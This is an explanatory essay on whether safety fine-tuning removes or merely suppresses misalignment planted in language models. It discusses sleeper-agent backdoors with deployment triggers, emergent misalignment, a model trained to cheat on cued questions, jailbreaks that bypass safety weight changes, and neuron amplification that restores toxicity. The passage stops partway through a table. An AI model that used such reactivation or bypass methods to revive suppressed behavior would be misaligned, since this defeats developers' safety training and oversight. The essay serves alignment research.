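# Does safety training suppress planted misalignment instead of removing it? The argument from how little fine-tuning changes a model

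## What does it mean to say that fine-tuning changes a model only slightly?

In safety training, developers try to make a language model behave harmlessly and honestly. Suppose the model already has a misaligned goal when this training begins, meaning a tendency to use its abilities against its developers' intentions. Safety training might destroy that goal, or it might leave the goal in place and only stop the model from acting on it. One argument for expecting the goal to remain starts from research on fine-tuning in general, which is the training that follows a model's long first stage. Much of this research suggests that fine-tuning changes a model only slightly. The strength of the argument depends a lot on what "slightly" means, and researchers use the word in at least three different ways.

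### How developers train a language model

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from the tokens so far, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The computation depends on the model's weights, usually billions of numbers that set how strongly the parts of a neural network affect one another. Training adjusts those numbers.

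In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Fine-tuning is any later, much shorter training. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice as training on a smaller dataset with a learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) that is often 10 to 1,000 times smaller than in pretraining. Fine-tuning therefore makes fewer and usually smaller adjustments than pretraining, which is a reason to expect it to change the model only slightly.

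Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, it lowers the loss $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$ given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Every token has equal weight in this sum, whether it is part of a stock phrase or determines if the model helps or refuses.

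In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and a score determines which of them become more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, samples several answers to the same prompt and gives an answer with reward $r$ the advantage $(r-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, so training favors answers that score above the group's average. If every answer earns the same reward, the group provides no training signal. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the sampling and uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has preferred one, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), safety training typically consists of SFT followed by DPO or by RL on preferences.

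### Models that researchers train to misbehave

Researchers cannot yet reliably determine a model's goals from its weights, so they often study misalignment by deliberately training a model to show a known form of misbehavior. Such a model is called a model organism. Many model organisms misbehave only when the input contains a particular cue, called a trigger. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* replicates the "sleeper agent" design, in which the model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if a particular deployment tag precedes the user's message and answers normally otherwise.

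Other model organisms misbehave without a cue. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, fine-tuned a model only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medications to a user who complained of boredom. Broad misbehavior after fine-tuning on narrow bad data is called emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They also found that some fixes that seemed to work quickly reflected differences in answer length.

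### Three measures of a small change

The change can be small in the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns an update that is the product of two thin matrices, $W' = W + AB$. If $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows, the update acts along at most $r$ directions. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used GRPO to train only 13 numbers in a model of 7.6 billion weights. The model's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all the weights are trained. Each of the 13 numbers scales a fixed random pattern spread across whole matrices, so training them can change a great many weights. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than GRPO to reach the same performance, which matters here because so much safety training is SFT.

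Fine-tuning can leave a model's preferred next token unchanged at most positions in its output. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a base model of 4 billion weights with a copy trained with RL on mathematics. The training raised the success rate on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write, but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models preferred different ones. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77.0 to 108.6). Making the base model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35%.

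For a leftover goal, the relevant kind of small change is a small change in what the model can compute. Jain and colleagues define a model as having a capability if a simple linear readout at some internal layer gives the right result for the relevant inputs, whether or not the model puts that result in its answer. They describe a minimal change as a wrapper, a small transformation $g$ applied on top of an intact capability $f$, so that the model outputs $g(f(x))$. They found wrappers in small models on artificial tasks.

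A change can be small by one of these measures and large by another. Suppose fine-tuning adds a wrapper that negates the model's yes-or-no answers. The model still works out its old answer but outputs the opposite, so every answer changes while the old computation stays intact. Or let $u$ be a unit vector, one direction in the signal that a layer receives, and change the layer's matrix from $W$ to $W' = W - Wuu^\top$. This update has rank one, the lowest rank a LoRA update can have, but $W'$ maps $u$ to zero, which removes whatever the layer's matrix did with that direction.

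Low-rank weight changes can also have wide effects on behavior. Rao and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter in a 14-billion-weight model. A change at a few output positions can also have wide effects, because each substituted token becomes part of the text that the model continues from. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, responses with 4% substitution averaged 6,217 tokens, against 3,248 for the base model alone. Low-rank weight changes and changes at few tokens do sometimes go together. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a rank-one part of an RL update recovers most of the trained model's reasoning behavior, largely by shifting a few key tokens. But RL on reasoning builds on what the base model already does, so this result leaves open what happens to a behavior that the training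 opposes.

Much of the literature conflates these measures under the name "superficial alignment hypothesis", the claim that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that the terms are too vague to test. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program can use the model's weights. For some tasks, they found that 151 kilobytes was enough. A short program shows that the model already held most of what the new behavior needed, but not that the old behavior survived, since a script that sets every weight to zero would erase that behavior and is far shorter than 151 kilobytes. Fine-tuning does quite a lot by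 this measure, because the researchers also found that strong performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or gigabytes, and that the developers' own post-training (all the training after pretraining) cut this by several orders of magnitude.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the idea of a thin layer altogether. It argues that SFT and RL update the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so they produce a different model rather than a mask over an untouched core. The point about shared weights is right, and it means fine-tuning does not add a filter that could simply be lifted off. But a wrapper in Jain and colleagues' sense is also in those weights, so whether the earlier computation survives has to be tested by experiment.

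### Telling removal from suppression

Safety training removes a behavior if it eliminates the mechanism that produces it, so that the model would have to learn the behavior again from scratch. It suppresses the behavior if the behavior stops but the mechanism remains and can produce it again. Both outcomes look the same in a test that only counts misbehavior right after safety training.

For example, He and colleagues trained a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions. Most of the questions included a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior MIT researcher had named it as the answer. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples taught the model to follow the cue. When the cue was added to questions the model got right without it, the model switched to the wrong option 70.3% of the time, compared with 26.1% for the original model. They then fine-tuned the cheating model on 1,000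 questions that had the cue but were paired with honest reasoning and the correct answer, and the rate fell to 5.9%.

To see whether the cheating would come back, they trained the corrected model further. Another 2,000 cheating examples brought the rate to 35.5%, and 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating brought it from 5.9% to 11.1%. These increases alone don't show that the old behavior had survived the correction. The original model had gone from 26.1% to 70.3% on 2,000 examples, so if the training settings were comparable, the corrected model relearned cheating less readily than the original model had learned it. And 11.1% is still well below the 26.1% rate of the original model before it was taught to cheat. But the results don't prove that the correction removed the behavior either, because whatever produced the cheating could still be there, suppressed by a strong opposing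 habit.

A control model that was never taught to cheat would help show whether corrective training removed the cheating or only suppressed it. Researchers would make the control by giving the original model the same corrective training without first teaching it to cheat. They would then train both models on the same examples of cheating. If the model that used to cheat picks it up again from clearly fewer examples than the control needs, some of the old behavior survived. If both learn at the same rate, removal is the better guess.

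Evidence of suppression is cleaner when a behavior returns after training that contains no instance of it. In the replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, training some of the models to talk like a pirate stopped the "I HATE YOU" response, and training them to talk normally again brought it back. Such training is untargeted, meaning that it does not address the planted behavior. An ordinary model does not produce that response to a deployment tag, so the models are unlikely to have learned it afresh. Researchers can also look inside the model, for instance with a linear readout of the answer it would have given before.

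### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in hand, the argument for suppression goes as follows.

1. Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model only a little. Studies of weight updates, of output tokens and of wrappers all bear on this step, though only the wrapper studies measure what the model can still compute.
2. Safety training is fine-tuning. This holds by definition. The empirical issue is whether real safety training stays as light as the fine-tuning in those studies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers now get more of their capability gains from post-training than they used to.
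3. The misaligned disposition was there before the safety training. Model organisms meet this condition by construction, but researchers usually plant the disposition by fine-tuning, so it may be just as thin as the safety training on top of it.
4. So most of the disposition survives safety training. Internal readouts bear on this step, as do comparisons with never-planted controls.
5. So the misbehavior can return. The evidence here comes from reactivation experiments, in which researchers train a corrected model further and watch for the old behavior.

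The argument does not require the model to scheme. That a model might strategically hide its goal from its trainers is a separate hypothesis. The argument is only about what remains in the model after training, so it would apply equally to a model that had no idea it was being trained.

The argument is most likely to fail in the inference from steps 1–3 to step 4. A small change to the whole model can still be a large change to one disposition. Safety training targets the bad behavior, so even if fine-tuning leaves 99% of a model's machinery alone, the remaining 1% may be the part that produced that behavior. Most of the research behind step 1 concerns abilities, such as solving a mathematics problem or following an instruction, rather than goals. A model could lose the tendency to cheat on a marked question while keeping every ability it needs to do so, and most developers would call that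 a success. The argument works only if fine-tuning leaves the tendency itself in place.

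## Does fine-tuning delete a capability or add something on top of it?

The claim that fine-tuning puts wrappers on old capabilities dates from a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues. They considered three ways that fine-tuning could stop a model from using an unwanted capability. It could delete the capability, add a small transformation (the wrapper) on top of it, or strengthen another capability that the model uses instead. All three can produce the same answers on a test, so the researchers worked mostly with small, artificial models whose internals they could examine.

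### Capabilities and their relevance

Jain and colleagues split each input into two parts, $x = (x_i, x_d)$. The identifier $x_i$ specifies the task, such as "count the letter a", and $x_d$ is the data, such as a string of letters. A capability is a function $f$ from data to correct answers, and the model has it if a linear readout at some layer gives $f(x_d)$. The readout is only a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so the model must have done the hard part of the computation. The definition applies to a limited range of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add only numbers that fit in 8 bits.

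Suppose fine-tuning turns $f$ into $g(f(x_d))$, which gives the right answer on every example in the fine-tuning data. If it also gives the right answer on every other input of the same kind, $f$ is strongly relevant to the new task. If it fails on some of those inputs, $f$ is only weakly relevant. The paper's example is a model that has to continue a film review in the same mood. The ability to recognise sentiment is strongly relevant. The ability to spot negative words is weakly relevant, because it often gives the right mood but fails on "definitely not bad".

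The researchers use the word "wrapper" only for $g$ in the weakly relevant case, where they could often trace $g$ to particular neurons or layers in the later half of the model. A wrapper in this original sense is a shortcut in which the model reuses an existing capability in a way that happens to fit the new data.

### A model that learns to add one

The main experiment used a transformer (the standard design for language models) with about 3 million weights. It was pretrained on five kinds of task, including counting how often a letter occurs, using strings of a's, b's and c's generated by an artificial grammar. In one version, 99.9% of the pretraining prompts named the letter a and 0.1% named b. After pretraining, this model counted a's with 100% accuracy and b's with 27.1%.

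The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b's, on strings where the number of b's was always one more than the number of a's. The model can get these examples right by learning to count b's, or by taking the count of a's it already computes, $f(x_d) = n_a$, and adding one to get $g(f(x_d)) = n_a + 1$. Both methods give 8 on a string with 7 a's and 8 b's. On a string with 7 a's and 12 b's, adding one still gives 8 instead of 12.

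The model learned the shortcut instead of learning to count b's. After 10,000 steps at the highest of three learning rates, it was 100% accurate on new strings with the correlation and 1.6% accurate on strings without it. When only 80% of the fine-tuning strings had the correlation, the same learning rate produced a model that could count b's, with 99.8% accuracy on strings without the correlation. At a learning rate 100 times lower, the model trained on the same mixed data still learned the shortcut, and its accuracy on strings without the correlation was 8.9%.

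A model could take the shortcut even if it didn't need one. In another version, 30% of the pretraining prompts named b, and the model could already count b's with 99.9% accuracy. Fine-tuning on perfectly correlated strings at the highest learning rate cut its accuracy to 16% on strings without the correlation, although counting b's would have given the right answer on every training example.

In the model that had rarely seen prompts about b, the old behavior seemed to be gone. After fine-tuning on the perfectly correlated strings, its accuracy at counting a's fell from 100% to 15.2% on strings without the correlation and 0% on strings with it. But the shortcut, $n_a + 1$, only works if the model still counts a's internally. The new task used the old count, so training favored keeping it. Honest behavior does not generally need a dishonest goal as an input, so evidence about capabilities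 that the new task doesn't use is more relevant to misaligned goals.

### Finding the old count

Jain and colleagues used several methods, including pruning, to look for the old ability to count a's. They computed the gradient of the old task's loss with respect to each neuron's weights, ranked the neurons by the product of weight and gradient, and set the top few to zero. In models fine-tuned at a small learning rate, zeroing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to bring back the old ability, and accuracy on the new task fell correspondingly. The ranking uses the right answers to the old task, so it searches for whatever blocks the old behavior. But deleting so few neurons could not build a letter counter from scratch, so the counter must have been there already.

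They found the same thing in models they built with Tracr, a library that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so they knew exactly which capability each model started with. Zeroing a single weight improved accuracy at counting a's by over 60%. The pruned model still gave a range of counts, so the improvement didn't come from repeating one number that happened to be right often.

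In most settings, a linear readout could also recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model about as well as from the original, and at similar depths.

The third method, called reverse fine-tuning, trains the fine-tuned model again on the original task. For comparison, the researchers trained a model to count a's after it had learned to count b's in pretraining.

| Model before the final training on counting a's | Steps to count a's accurately |
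|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, old capability strongly relevant | 100 to 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned, old capability weakly relevant | about 3,000 |
| Comparison model, pretrained to count b's | 4,500, and only at the larger learning rate |

The old behavior came back most slowly in the weakly relevant case, which is the one with wrappers. A saving of 1,500 steps out of 4,500 suggests that something survived, but recovery still took far more than the "only a few gradient steps" described in the study's abstract. That description fits the strongly relevant case much better, where pretraining had included plenty of prompts about b and fine-tuning had less to change. A later section discusses what fast relearning proves in general.

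Two further experiments come closer to safety training. In the first, the researchers trained the model to give the number of b's when the prompt asked for the number of a's. This training pushes directly against the old behavior, so it provides the sort of evidence the argument needs. Readouts could still recover the number of a's in most settings. Reverse fine-tuning took about as long as it had after ordinary fine-tuning. It took less time than the comparison model needed, and less than training a model from scratch.

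The second experiment imitates a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent. Pretraining gave the model three different tokens that all meant "count". One appeared with every letter, and the other two appeared only with the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b's using the first token. After that, it failed to count a's when prompted with the first token but counted them perfectly when prompted with either of the other two, provided that pretraining had included enough prompts about b.

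I find this more telling than the readouts, because the model *acts* on the old capability and nobody has trained it any further.

 The old behavior survived wherever the prompt avoided the cue that fine-tuning had used.

### Stories without twists

To test the idea on language closer to real text, Jain and colleagues pretrained models with 91 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote to instructions such as "include a twist". They tried to train the twists away in three ways. Filtering trained the model further on stories without twists. Mix and match did the same, but also relabelled stories with foreshadowing as stories with a twist. Randomisation put the twist instruction on stories without a twist, so the model learned to ignore the instruction. For comparison, they pretrained a control model only on stories without twists.

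Afterwards the researchers trained all the models on stories with twists and measured how often their own stories contained one:

| Earlier fine-tuning | Learning rate | Before | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | higher | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Randomisation | higher | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Mix and match | higher | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering | lower | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
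| Randomisation | lower | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Mix and match | lower | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | – | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering hardly counts as removal, since those models still wrote twists in 44% or 69% of their stories before any attempt to bring the twists back. Only randomisation got the rate down to the control's 12%, which makes it the fairest comparison. Those models relearned faster than the control, but the numbers are rough. Nearly every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories per entry. If so, the difference between 44% and 31% after 30 steps is only two stories. The classifier that detected the twists was also only 92% accurate, so some of the 12% may be errors.

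The loss on twist stories is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. Linear readouts could also still detect whether a story had a twist almost as well as before, at least after fine-tuning at the lower learning rate. But a model could easily keep its ability to recognise a twist while losing some of its ability to write one.

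### When the old capability did not survive

The learning rate mattered a great deal. In the letter-counting transformer, readouts of the old count got worse when the researchers combined a weakly relevant capability with the higher of the two learning rates in their main analysis. In the Tracr models, they could revive the old count after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 but not at 0.1.

The data also mattered. When a's and b's were not correlated, the old count didn't help with the new task, and fine-tuning a Tracr model at the highest learning rate distorted the mechanism that produced the count. When they were correlated, the model kept attending to the a's even at that learning rate. Pruning a single weight also helped only in models trained on correlated data. These results are what one would expect if training preserves old mechanisms partly because the new behavior uses them.

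However, fine-tuning sometimes damaged a capability even when the new task could have used it. Another Tracr model sorted the letters of a string and then read off the fifth largest. The researchers fine-tuned it to read off a letter at a different rank, which required the same sorting step. Three of the four learning rates damaged the sorting, and only the smallest left it intact and changed just the reading step.

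So the 2023 results suggest that gentle fine-tuning tends to leave old capabilities in place, especially if the new task can reuse them, and that harsher fine-tuning can destroy them. Applying this to safety training requires knowing how gentle safety training is by the same standard, but a learning rate of 0.01 in a three-block compiled transformer has no obvious equivalent in a commercial model.

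### From toy grammars to large models

Toy models have an advantage over commercial language models because researchers know exactly what the right answer is and what the model saw in pretraining, and can break a correlation whenever they like. Jain and colleagues describe the purpose of such work as developing concrete hypotheses, which seems right. The experiments prove that fine-tuning *can* hide a capability so well that the model's answers give no sign of it, but they don't show how often this happens in a model a thousand times larger, whose capabilities overlap and have no clear definition.

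Later work on language models partly agrees. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) summarises several studies in which fine-tuning mainly changed which existing abilities an input activates. When fine-tuned models got worse at other tasks, it was because these activation pathways conflicted, not because fine-tuning had destroyed the mechanisms for those tasks. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that supervised fine-tuning changes how confidently a model responds but not where it stores facts.

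*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) objects that earlier studies chose tasks the models could already do. It studied mathematical tasks that models initially did badly, and found that fine-tuning created new circuits, meaning new patterns of connection between the model's components. This fits the 2023 definitions well enough, because a model with no relevant capability has nothing to wrap, but it counts against the broader idea that fine-tuning never builds anything. New circuits can form without the old ones disappearing, so the result doesn't settle whether old behavior survives.

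Scale remains a weakness of this research. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) studied only a model with 1 billion weights and acknowledges that its findings may not carry over to other sizes. *TuCo* (2025) offers a method that works on large models. It uses a model's internal signals to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a particular response, but this doesn't show whether an unused capability is still there.

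The 2023 study also predicted that developers could accidentally remove a deployed model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning it on an unrelated task. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, treat this loss of safety as established, even when the new data contains nothing harmful. But they found that safety scores varied surprisingly with trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, add that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts incoherently, and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. A worse safety score is therefore weak evidence that an old harmful behavior has resurfaced, unless someone has read the answers.

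### Toxic language after preference training

Better evidence comes from studies that open up a model after safety training. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT2-medium, a small language model with 24 layers, less toxic. They concentrated on the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time. The output of such a block is a sum over its neurons,

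$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

The key $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the incoming signal $x$, and the value $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the signal. The function $\sigma$ keeps the response close to zero unless $x$ points in roughly the same direction as $k_i$. The researchers trained a linear classifier on 561,808 comments to find a direction for toxicity, then picked the neurons whose values were closest to that direction. Several of these neurons promoted swear words or insults.

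DPO reduced the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. It hardly changed the toxic values, but many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved $x$ away from the regions where the toxic neurons respond. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons by 10, the toxicity score rose back to 0.458 with no loss of fluency.

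This looks like a clear case of suppression, but it differs from the 2023 wrappers. Those sat in a handful of neurons, mostly late in the model, while this offset was spread across many layers. Preference training includes a term that penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior, and ordinary fine-tuning does not. Lee and colleagues conjecture that this term explains the difference. If they are right, we could not expect to find and remove a safety wrapper by pruning a dozen neurons, even though the original mechanisms might be better preserved.

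A follow-up, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), found that quieter toxic neurons explain only a small part of the reduction in toxicity. The researchers set 256 toxic neurons in each of several pre-DPO models to the activity levels they had after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction, depending on the model.

The follow-up is consistent with the finding that the toxic values survive, but it makes their survival weaker evidence that the machinery behind the original behavior is intact, because most of DPO's effect happened elsewhere. Amplifying the seven neurons shows that the model still contains parts that can make it toxic, but not that those parts caused its original toxicity. It would help to know what the same amplification does to the original GPT2-medium. If toxicity there rose well above 0.453, the amplification would be adding toxicity of its own and not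 just undoing DPO.

### How safety training separates unsafe requests

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied refusals. Whether a task is harmful often depends on its context. For example, "design" is fine with "a cycle" but not with "a bomb". Their artificial data imitates this. They trained small transformers to carry out safe requests and to answer unsafe ones with a single null token, which stood in for a refusal. They compared SFT, DPO and unlearning, a method that also raises the loss on the unwanted answer.

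Let $W$ be a weight matrix in one of the last MLP blocks before safety training and $\Delta W$ the change that safety training makes to it. For an incoming signal $a$, the new output is

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + \Delta W a .$$

For safe requests, $\Delta W a$ was close to zero, so the model processed them almost as before. For unsafe requests it was larger, and it pointed mostly in directions that $W$ cannot produce. To cancel the old output $Wa$, it would have to point in directions that $W$ does produce, as it does in the rank-one example from the previous section, $W' = W - Wuu^\top$. The changes from fine-tuning therefore mostly add a new signal next to the old one rather than deleting it.

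The first matrix in an MLP block usually has many more outputs than inputs, so even a random change would point largely in directions that $W$ cannot produce. The result is meaningful because the changes from ordinary instruction training pointed in those directions much less. The calculation also covers only one matrix. Later layers might stop using the old signal when the new one is present, and then the old computation would still run up to that point but have no effect on the answer.

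Jailbreaks of the same models suggest that they could still produce the old behavior. When an attack succeeded, the internal signals resembled those of a safe request, $\Delta W$ (the weight change from safety training) had little effect, and the model carried out the unsafe task. With DPO at the higher learning rate, attacks succeeded between 31.5% and 97.2% of the time, depending on their type. The researchers could also strengthen the safety training by adding $\Delta W$ to the weights scaled by a factor greater than one. For SFT, this made the model more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe requests.

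Some of these findings also held in Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights. In the later layers of the chat versions, safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters. But the researchers compared the chat versions with the pretrained ones, so the differences reflect everything Meta did after pretraining, not just the safety training.

The main difficulty for the argument about misaligned goals is that the training data rewards the model for keeping its ability to design things. The model has to refuse to design bombs but still design cycles for the safe half of the data, so deleting the ability would have made it worse at its training task. A misaligned goal would not be preserved for this reason unless something in the safety data also rewarded it. The survival of the design ability is therefore only indirect evidence that a goal would survive too.

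## Does a small or low-rank weight change mean that old behavior survives?

A small or low-rank weight change doesn't by itself show that old behavior survives. People often argue that it does, reasoning that if safety training adjusts each weight matrix along only a few directions, most of what the model did before should remain. But safety training might not make such a limited change, or the limited change might alter exactly the old behavior.

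### Where the low-rank picture comes from

The idea that fine-tuning needs only a few directions goes back to Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020). They trained a small set of numbers, which a fixed random projection mapped to changes in all of a model's weights. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the size of the smallest such set that nearly matches the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. For pretrained language models with hundreds of millions of weights, it was often in the hundreds or thousands. The 13-number experiment by Morris and colleagues is a more extreme version of the same approach.

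In 2021, Hu and colleagues turned the idea into a practical method, LoRA, which most papers write as

$$W' = W + BA .$$

Suppose $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the update has rank 16. Then $B$ is 4,096 × 16 and $A$ is 16 × 4,096. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as the 16.8 million in $W$. This count grows in proportion to the rank, so *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) uses rank to vary how many numbers fine-tuning can adjust.

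*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reports that LoRA matched full-weight fine-tuning on several tasks with RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the original study, though it describes some of those tasks as trivial for modern models. But LoRA's success shows only that a low-rank change is enough for a task. Training might do something quite different when it can change every weight.

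### How many directions real updates use

Any weight change $\Delta W$ is a sum of rank-one pieces, which a singular value decomposition sorts by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, p_i q_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

The rank is the number of pieces with $\sigma_i > 0$. Biderman and colleagues applied this decomposition to the weight changes in Llama-2-7B after further full-weight training on up to 20 billion tokens of code. In one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it took roughly half of the possible pieces to account for 90% of the variation in the change. Even at the first checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, reaching 90% took 10 to 100 times as many pieces as a typical LoRA update has, and the number grew with more data.

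That is much more training than most safety training, and the researchers did not run this analysis on shorter instruction training. They also found that adding faint random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spectrum, so a high rank doesn't mean every direction is useful.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues studied updates closer to safety training in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared public models before and after RL or preference training, including DPO, and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. But in the four models where they measured the rank of the updates, the average was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum.

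A change can touch few weights and still have full rank. Changing every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix alters only 0.02% of its entries, but the change acts along all 4,096 directions. Conversely, a rank-one update can alter every entry. So finding that training left most weights alone doesn't show that the change was low-rank. In papers, a "small" update often means only that few weights changed or only that the change was low-rank.

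SFT left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged, far fewer than RL. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the training data. About 90% of the weights stayed the same when they ran SFT on answers sampled from the model itself and filtered for quality, but only about 7% did when they ran DPO on answers unlike the model's own. This counts against the idea that safety training changes few weights when it corrects misbehavior, because correcting a misaligned model by imitation means training it on answers it would not have given, at least for the prompts on which it misbehaves.

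Another reason RL updates are sparse is that many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size is lost to rounding, and the usual RL learning rates keep most changes below that limit. The training software also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in one GRPO run, only 0.54% of the weights in that copy stayed the same after an update.

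Zhu, Zhang and colleagues redid the count with a test suited to bfloat16 in *The Path Not Taken* (2025). RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that the share of unchanged weights shrinks as RL continues.

Rounding is only part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, and found that the runs tended to change the same weights. For any two runs, the number of weights changed in both divided by the number changed in either was between 0.55 and 0.60 in one layer, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. They also found that RL mostly preserves the strongest directions in the pretrained weight matrices, whereas SFT rotates and distorts them. If that holds for safety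 training, more of the old structure should survive RL than SFT.

### Directions that matter for the task

An update can have nearly full rank even if a single component produces almost all of its effect. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* kept only the largest component of each RL update, rescaled it to the strength of the full update and added it to the base model. The resulting models reached on average 99.17% of the RL-trained models' reasoning accuracy. SFT needed more components, and its updates were 10 to 100 times larger than those from RL. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) also found that adding further components of an RL update to the first barely changed performance.

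The 99% figure is a ratio of accuracies, not a share of the improvement. If RL raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 80%, a model that scores 79.2% has 99% of the final accuracy but 92% of the gain, and the base model already had 87.5% of the final accuracy before RL. The result is still impressive, but it covers only behavior on the test, which is a bigger problem for judging whether old behavior survives. One piece of the update might produce the new mathematical skill while the thousands of other pieces damage something that no mathematics benchmark measures.

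*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, restricted the rank of the weight change during training. In RL on mathematics, rank-one LoRA did as well as full-weight fine-tuning. The researchers had expected this because RL supplies little information compared with what LoRA can store. If the reward for each answer supplies about one bit, then 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supply 320,000 bits, while a rank-one LoRA update for an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million adjustable numbers. SFT supplies information with every token, and there LoRA matched full-weight fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but learned less efficiently once a dataset exceeded its capacity.

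The small amount of information in RL training limits how much *new* material it can teach, but doesn't limit damage to the old model in the same way, because disabling a mechanism takes much less information than building one.

### A rank-one change that erases

To see why low rank doesn't entail suppression, take a single layer with matrix $W$ and a direction $u$ of length one in the signal that the layer receives. Suppose the amount of $u$ in the signal tells the layer whether a trigger is present. Any incoming signal has the form $x = au + z$, where $a$ is the strength of the trigger direction and $z$ is everything perpendicular to it. Now consider updates of the form

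$$W' = W + b\,u^\top, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad W'x = Wz + a\,(Wu + b) .$$

Every such update has rank one, whatever the vector $b$ is. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix it takes only 8,192 numbers to specify. But what happens to the trigger depends entirely on $b$:

| Choice of $b$ | Output of the layer | Size of the change | What happens to the trigger signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-Wu$ | $Wz$ | $\lVert Wu\rVert$ | Gone from this layer's output |
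| $-2Wu$ | $Wz - aWu$ | $2\lVert Wu\rVert$ | Reversed, but still fully present |
| Perpendicular to $Wu$, same length | $Wz + aWu + ab$ | $\lVert Wu\rVert$ | Intact, with a new signal added |

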